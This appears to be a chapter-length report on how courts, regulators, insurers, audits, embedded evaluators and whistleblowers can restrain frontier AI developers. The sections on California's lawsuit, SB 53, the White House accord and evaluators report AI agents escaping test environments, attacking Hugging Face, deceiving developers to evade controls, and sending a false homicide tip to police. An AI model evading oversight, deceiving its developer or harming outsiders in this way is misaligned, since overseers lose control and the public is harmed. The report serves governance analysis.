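Morley, Berger and Simmerman, in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, defend the trust as a way to bring experts with no financial stake into the choice of directors. They were Anthropic's outside lawyers on the project, so they know the details well but are not neutral. Anthropic designed the trust for extreme events and did not expect the trustees to intervene in ordinary business. It hoped that leaders who knew the trustees were there would test models carefully instead of putting speed first.

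Critics mainly complain that nobody has shown the trust can do anything its opponents dislike. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, written before the listing, objected that shareholders could apparently overrule or abolish the trust and that Anthropic had not published the terms. *What could be more topical on the EAF* argues that the trust and board are weak and open to investors' influence, and that in practice the need to raise money and keep up with rivals drives the company's decisions.

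The listing resolved part of the first complaint. Anthropic disclosed the share classes, the trust now elects a majority of the board, and outside investors can't outvote the founders to weaken the trust. But the founders and staff are now best placed to overrule the trust, and they are the people it most needs to restrain.

As at Meta, founder control helps safety stakeholders only if the founders are more cautious than the shareholders. If Anthropic's founders want to move too fast, only the trust can restrain them, so a regulator or employee who doubts the founders' caution should ask how long the trust could resist them.

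The structure also has some shareholder support, because Anthropic asked shareholders to approve the founders' voting control before the listing, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. Those shareholders included insiders, and the others may have accepted the terms to get a listing. Public investors then bought shares after being warned that the founders' interests might differ from theirs, a disclosure reported in UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*. Shareholders therefore have a weak case for objecting to the voting structure, though they can still object to a particular contract or acquisition.

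Trustees and safety committees could test their powers on smaller matters before an emergency. Anthropic's trustees could order an outside review of the next Risk Report even if nothing looks wrong, and OpenAI's committee could delay a release by a week to get a better answer to one question. If the companies cooperated, staff and investors would get used to these bodies sometimes refusing. If OpenAI resisted a week's delay, its committee would know not to rely on its power to impose a six-month one.

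## Outside checks: courts, regulators, auditors and whistleblowers

A board that refuses a popular leader may have to give way within a week. Courts and regulators can hold out for longer, because they don't need the support of the company's staff or investors. They may also have to step in where a company's own structure fails. Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, compared Google, OpenAI and Anthropic and concluded that all three ultimately put money ahead of mission when the two conflict, whatever their legal form. But outsiders usually know less than the directors and find out later, so they often respond to an expansion that has already happened.

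### What shareholders can sue over

Shareholders who think a leader has spent too much will seldom win in court. Under the business judgement rule, judges presume that directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed they were serving the company. A board that studied the figures and approved $100 billion of chips is safe from liability even if the chips turn out to be nearly worthless. The rule therefore gives almost complete protection to leaders who overspend because they are overconfident. Shareholders have a better chance if the leader was on both sides of a deal.

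Directors also have a duty of oversight, known as the Caremark duty after a Delaware case from 1996. They breach it if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system for learning about serious risks, or if they have one and knowingly ignore its warnings. In 2019 Delaware's Supreme Court let such a suit proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose products had caused a fatal listeria outbreak. The board had no committee on food safety and no regular procedure for discussing it. Boeing's directors faced a similar claim after two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, and settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid.

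If an AI developer's directors never asked whether its agents had escaped from tests, they would be in much the same position as Blue Bell's directors. But Delaware judges have refused to apply the duty to ordinary business risks, such as a bank's losses on subprime mortgages. The duty covers lawbreaking and threats to life, so it would not cover buying too many data centres. California's SB 53 could extend the duty, because a large developer that breaks its own safety framework now breaks the law. Directors who knowingly ignored repeated breaches might be personally liable.

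In Delaware, even a small shareholder can bring an oversight suit on the company's behalf, and can first ask for some of the board's records. But these suits are slow. Boeing's directors settled one three years after the first 737 MAX crash. Any money recovered goes to the company rather than to the people it harmed.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's shareholders can also sue to enforce the balance that a public benefit corporation's directors must strike. If the company is listed, plaintiffs need at least $2 million of its shares. That is about 24,000 shares at Anthropic's listing price of $83, so a fairly small fund could sue. If the company is private, plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of it, which would be $20 billion of shares in a developer worth $1 trillion. Few investors own that much, and those who do usually want the company to grow.

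Shareholders of an ordinary company can't rely on this argument. Meta shareholder James McRitchie argued that most investors own shares in many companies, so Meta's directors should consider the harm its conduct did to the rest of the economy. A Delaware judge dismissed his case in 2024 because the directors' duty is to maximise the value of Meta.

### Musk's case against OpenAI

State attorneys general can sue without owning shares because they protect charitable assets on the public's behalf. California's and Delaware's could act if the OpenAI Foundation's directors neglected its mission, and they can also enforce the terms OpenAI agreed with them in 2025. Their power over charitable assets doesn't extend to Anthropic, which has never been a charity.

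A private lawsuit to protect OpenAI's charitable purpose failed. Elon Musk, who had contributed $38 million to OpenAI as a non-profit, sued the company, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Microsoft in 2024. He accused them of "stealing a charity" by creating a for-profit business, and wanted the court to undo the change. On 18 May 2026 a federal jury in Oakland found that he had sued too late, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). Jurors decided that any harm to him had come before the cut-off dates for his three claims, which were August 2021, August 2022 and November 2021. The verdict was only advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed the case.

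The court therefore never had to decide whether OpenAI had broken its founding commitments, as International Business Times' *Elon Musk Refuses to Accept OpenAI Lawsuit Defeat* (2026) points out. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. His company xAI appealed to that court over the summer in a separate case about data-centre trade secrets.

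A plaintiff who waits until the consequences of a change in a developer's structure are clear may have lost the right to challenge it. It also matters who sues. Musk runs a rival developer, and OpenAI's lawyer called his lawsuit an attempt to sabotage a competitor.

The trial still gave the public information it would not otherwise have had. Zico Kolter testified that OpenAI's safety committee had twice formally asked the company to delay a model, and that nobody had pushed back. The committee's requests for more data had also caused delays on many other occasions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, found this encouraging but noted that few details are available about when and why the committee acted. Nobody outside OpenAI can say whether the committee would survive a refusal larger than these delays.

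### California's case against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, four months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names as defendants both the company and the OpenAI Foundation, which is supposed to restrain the company.

California's complaint alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, ignored or missed signs that they were escaping, and misled the public about its safeguards. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, blamed the company's internal culture, which he said put "growth and rapid model development" ahead of safety (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). He came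 close to directly accusing OpenAI of expanding further than safety stakeholders would endorse.

No court has tested these claims. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major developer has identified, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). The company also said it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one and strengthened its safeguards. Bonta's office had also been examining Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. Whatever the court decides, the suit is good evidence that California's attorney general, an important safety stakeholder, did not endorse how OpenAI tested its models.

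California relies on its unfair competition law, which covers misleading the public, and on public nuisance law. The unfair competition law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. OpenAI would owe at most $200,000 if a judge counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, but up to $2.5 billion if the judge counted a million misled customers. OpenAI probably has more to fear from a court order on how it tests its models. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that Bonta wants an order requiring the company to make its development and testing safe.

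Even an attorney general can struggle to get information. Bonta opened a formal investigation in September and issued a subpoena, a legal demand for documents, later that month. According to the complaint, OpenAI provided little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. A state that wants more has to persuade a judge to order it, which takes time.

### Shareholder proposals

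Shareholders can also ask a listed company to put a proposal on the ballot at its annual meeting. For the 2026 meetings, federal rules required them to have held at least $25,000 of shares for a year, $15,000 for two years or $2,000 for three. Companies can exclude proposals about ordinary business, which probably covers most decisions about how many chips to buy.

Among shareholder proposals on AI, requests for information have won the most support. In 2024, about 37% of the votes at Apple supported a report on its use of AI, and about 36% at Microsoft supported one on how it obtains training data. At Amazon, a proposal for a board committee on AI got only about 10%. None of the three was a proposal to build less, so the results are little evidence of whether shareholders thought the companies were expanding too far.

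At a founder-controlled company, a proposal can receive a small percentage of the vote even if most shareholders other than the founder supported it. At Meta's meeting in May 2026, ordinary Class A shares carried 34% of the votes present. If Zuckerberg held all the remaining votes and opposed a proposal, more than 17% of the total vote in favour would be a majority of the other shareholders' votes.

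Companies can now block such proposals more easily. For the season that ended in September 2026, staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, stopped ruling on most disputes over whether a company could exclude a proposal. A company with a reasonable basis for leaving one out could do so, and the shareholder's main recourse was to sue. Texas also lets listed companies based there raise the minimum holding needed to submit a proposal to $1 million or 3% of the shares.

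If the federal thresholds stay the same, someone who bought $25,000 of Anthropic's shares when trading began in November 2026 can't submit a shareholder proposal until November 2027. The company could sign many contracts and train several models in that time.

### When insurance would restrain a developer

An insurer can charge a careless developer more or refuse to cover it. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asks when this makes companies safer overall. Insurance can also create moral hazard, where companies become more careless because somebody else pays for their accidents.

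Insurance could help most where a company could cause more harm than it could pay for. Suppose an AI disaster would cost the public $1,000 billion, but the developer's owners can lose only the $100 billion their company is worth. The developer could spend $1 billion to cut the chance of disaster from 1% to 0.5%. This would save the public $5 billion on average but save the owners only $0.5 billion, so they wouldn't spend the money.

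Now suppose the law requires the developer to carry $300 billion of insurance. If the insurer prices the risk accurately, the precaution cuts the premium by 0.5% of $300 billion, or $1.5 billion, and is now worth its cost. But if the insurer charges every developer the same, the precaution saves nothing on the premium.

The owners also have little reason to buy this cover voluntarily, because it mostly pays for harm that they would never have to pay for. Trout therefore proposes that the law require developers to insure against catastrophic risks only. He would prefer an insurer that specialises in a few large developers and is ideally a mutual, owned by its customers. He would not let a developer meet the requirement through a captive, an insurer that the developer owns.

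If AI developers insured one another through a mutual, each would have a financial reason to care about its rivals' safety, because it would help pay for their accidents. The premium would also give an overconfident leader an outside estimate of the risk that he couldn't simply dismiss. But accident insurance wouldn't stop him from wasting money on data centres.

The main difficulty is pricing, because nobody has good data on AI catastrophes and insurers competing for customers may charge too little. Trout acknowledges that some insurers in other industries have encouraged box-ticking or helped customers hide information. He works for a company that insures AI, although he says it did not fund the research.

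### State laws on frontier AI

SB 53 applies most strictly to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Besides following their published frameworks, they must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. An attack by escaped agents that injures nobody doesn't automatically count as a critical safety incident, but it does if the model deceived its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A developer could easily dispute each of these conditions.

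The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic takes in as revenue in about eight minutes at its third-quarter rate. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows only 72 hours for reporting an incident and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Both laws are most useful for giving regulators and the public information, which an attorney general can use in a larger case. Neither lets the state decide how capable a model may be or how many chips a company may buy.

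Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, will require developers above the same $500 million threshold to commission outside compliance audits from 1 January 2028 and publish summaries, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). These audits could catch a developer that quietly waives its own rules, as OpenAI appears to have done with its Superalignment promise, but would be less useful against one that rewrites its rules first.

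Auditors also need to see confidential information without revealing their own methods. MINT Research describes a pilot in which an evaluator tested a Google model while Google could not see the test prompts. Hiding the prompts makes it harder for a developer to train its model to pass the test.

The leading developers will probably have released several more generations of models by January 2028. Reuters reports that some members of Congress have proposed independent security audits for the most powerful models. These audits could begin before then, but the proposal doesn't yet restrain developers.

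### A European fine beside a developer's budget

The European Union has larger penalties. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of the previous year's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand documents, run its own tests on a model and order a developer to withdraw it from the European market.

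Anthropic had revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Lévesque. If the fourth quarter only matches the third, the year's total will be about $50 billion, and the maximum fine in 2027 would be $1.5 billion. Here is how that compares with the company's plans and finances:

| Anthropic's finances | Amount | Maximum fine as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Average yearly cost of its five largest computing contracts | $103 billion | 1.5% |
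| Cash and short-term investments in June 2026 | $131.7 billion | 1.1% |
| One month of SpaceXAI's computing power at full capacity | $3.1 billion | 48% |
| Operating loss in the first nine months of 2026 | $1.26 billion | 119% |

The fine would more than double the nine-month operating loss, so shareholders would notice it. But it would pay for only about five days of computing power under the contracts, and the company could easily carry on with its plans.

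A developer also weighs the fine against what it gains by breaking the rules. Suppose it could earn an extra $5 billion by releasing a model before the required safeguards are ready, with a 25% chance that the Commission fines it. The fine would have to be more than $20 billion, or 40% of Anthropic's yearly revenue, to make the early release unprofitable on average. A fine of $1.5 billion wouldn't cancel out the gain even if the developer were certain to get caught.

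Alphabet's recent $5.2 billion European fine equalled about a tenth of its capital spending in the same quarter, and the company didn't cut its spending forecast. It may have expected the fine, so this doesn't prove that fines never work. An order to withdraw a model would be a bigger threat, because the developer would lose European sales while the order lasted.

### The White House accord

In the United States, the federal government has mostly relied on promises. Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's xAI. Kumari, in *US AI accord*, describes four layers of oversight that they agreed to:

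1. Technical controls that monitor models during training and use, and keep them from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and makes sure the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who also checks the controls.
4. An independent board committee that receives reports from both.

The accord is voluntary and only a page long. It doesn't name a common auditor or testing method, although the companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that it doesn't define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai's own firm sells such audits and would benefit from stricter standards, but she is right that the accord leaves these points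 undefined.

Some of the promises also required little change. Anthropic's board already had a safety and risk committee, and the OpenAI Foundation already had one that could halt releases. For these two companies, the outside auditor was the more important addition.

The government may be becoming less relaxed about AI incidents. On 4 October, President Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy, with a report due in 120 days, in early February 2027 (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). After Anthropic disclosed that its AI had sent a false homicide tip to Philadelphia police, the force warned that reporting security incidents and repairing the harm "is not optional" (VandeHei and Allen, *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule*, 2026). A company with government contracts might treat this warning as binding even though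 it isn't law.

Voluntary promises can also become partly enforceable once a company repeats them in public. California is suing OpenAI partly over what it told people about its safeguards. A developer that advertised an independent audit but never commissioned one could face the same kind of claim.

### What the embedded evaluators can see

Dario Amodei and Sam Altman both promised in September to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic first named the consulting firm Accenture, which it pays directly and with which it already runs a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture therefore doesn't meet the standard that a group of evaluators argued for in an open letter, which is that people in this role shouldn't have other significant business with the developer.

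Anthropic has since given six METR researchers much better access, including company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly like those of its own risk assessment teams, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. It gave up its right to block what they publish, except for a few categories of confidential material, and METR can say publicly if it thinks a removal was unjustified.

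On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table compares these agreements with METR's work at Anthropic, using details from Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Models, safety practices and risk management | Anthropic can request the removal of customer data, legal advice and details of model design |
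| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | It can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning | It covers one training run, with a broader study of monitoring still under discussion |
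| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | It works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | It lasts six weeks, and results on internal-only models stay private |

OpenAI's arrangements for outside evaluators fall well short of the "employee-like access" that Altman had promised. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, as saying that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal messages and only two seem able to talk to employees. If an employee without prior approval contacts Apollo, one of the evaluators, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before the two can have a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees and that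 it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Mowshowitz is glad the work is happening and thinks OpenAI chose well, but he points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. They may find that a model is dangerous but not that a leader ignored the rule for dangerous models. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI had also asked for time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. That is reasonable for a security flaw an attacker could use, but it could also delay bad news until after a release.

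METR's position at Anthropic is stronger, although METR helped invent the kind of safety policy it now has to assess. Desai warns that evaluators may be less objective about controls they helped design. This warning applies only loosely to METR, which didn't write Anthropic's rules, but a second evaluator with the same access would make the findings more convincing.

Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to know what test results mean outside the specific conditions of the test. Even with good access, evaluators cannot stop a release under any of the published terms, so someone who can must act on their findings.

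### Whistleblowers

Employees can reveal what a leader keeps from auditors and directors. SB 53 protects staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report violations of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Large developers must provide an anonymous channel for these reports, update the employee monthly, and brief officers and directors quarterly.

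An employee who suffers retaliation for whistleblowing can sue. Once the employee shows that the whistleblowing contributed to the punishment, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. This burden of proof helps employees because employers can nearly always find another reason to dismiss someone.

SB 53's whistleblower protection covers reports to the attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's managers, and colleagues with the power to investigate. It doesn't cover reports to journalists or embedded evaluators.

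OpenAI dismissed three employees in October 2026 for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this, and outsiders can't tell who is right. But Balesni said former colleagues were now afraid to speak, and evaluators learn much less from frightened staff. A developer could fix this by promising in writing not to punish anyone for telling its embedded evaluators the truth about safety.

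SB 53 doesn't protect employees who report that a leader is wasting shareholders' money, such as a finance manager who discovers that nobody needs the next data centre. Building too much isn't illegal in itself. Federal securities law does protect people who report that a company has misled investors, and awards them 10% to 30% of the penalties if these exceed $1 million. The manager would therefore have a stronger claim to protection if the company had also given investors a false forecast.

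### Matching the remedy to the cause

Outside checks are much better at limiting harm to the public than at protecting shareholders from waste. If a leader expands the company at shareholders' expense without breaking the law or having a personal interest in a deal, outsiders can do little except vote against him or sell their shares. Shareholders then have to rely on the board and the leader's own stake in the company to restrain him.

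Checking a leader's hubris requires an outside opinion that he can't ignore. An insurer's premium comes closest, because he has to pay it even if he thinks the insurer has misjudged the risk. He can ignore an evaluator's report unless a board committee or regulator makes him act on it.

Limiting expansion driven by competition requires rules that apply to every rival at once, since a lawsuit against one company may just help the others. Evaluators and whistleblowers can still help indirectly, because a leader who fears that rivals would cheat on a mutual limit has less reason to refuse one if people inside those companies can report cheating.

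The table rates how well each check would address the four causes of overreach if it worked as its supporters intend. Several of the checks have barely been tried.

| Check | Empire building | Hubris | Competition | Outside harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholder suits | Weak, unless the leader has a conflict of interest | Weak, because judges protect honest mistakes | None | Moderate if directors ignored lawbreaking or threats to life |
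| Attorneys general | Weak, except over charitable assets | Moderate if a court orders safer testing | Weak, because each suit targets one company | Strong if a court orders changes |
| Shareholder proposals | Moderate if votes are equal, weak under founder control | Weak, though they can request forecasts | None | Weak |
| Compulsory catastrophe insurance | Weak | Strong on accident risk, none on investment returns | Moderate if every developer must buy it | Strong if premiums reflect each developer's risk |
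| State laws and audits | Weak | Weak to moderate, depending on who acts on the findings | Moderate, because rivals face the same rules | Moderate |
| European fines and withdrawal orders | Weak | Weak | Moderate for developers that sell in Europe | Weak for fines, strong for withdrawal orders |
| White House accord | None | Weak | Weak, because companies can leave it | Weak until standards exist |
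| Embedded evaluators | Weak | Moderate if the board must respond to them | Moderate as a way to verify a mutual limit | Moderate with access like METR's at Anthropic |
| Whistleblowers | Moderate if the company misled investors | Moderate if they reveal warnings the leader dismissed | Moderate as a way to expose cheating | Strong as a source of information, but they can't compel anything |
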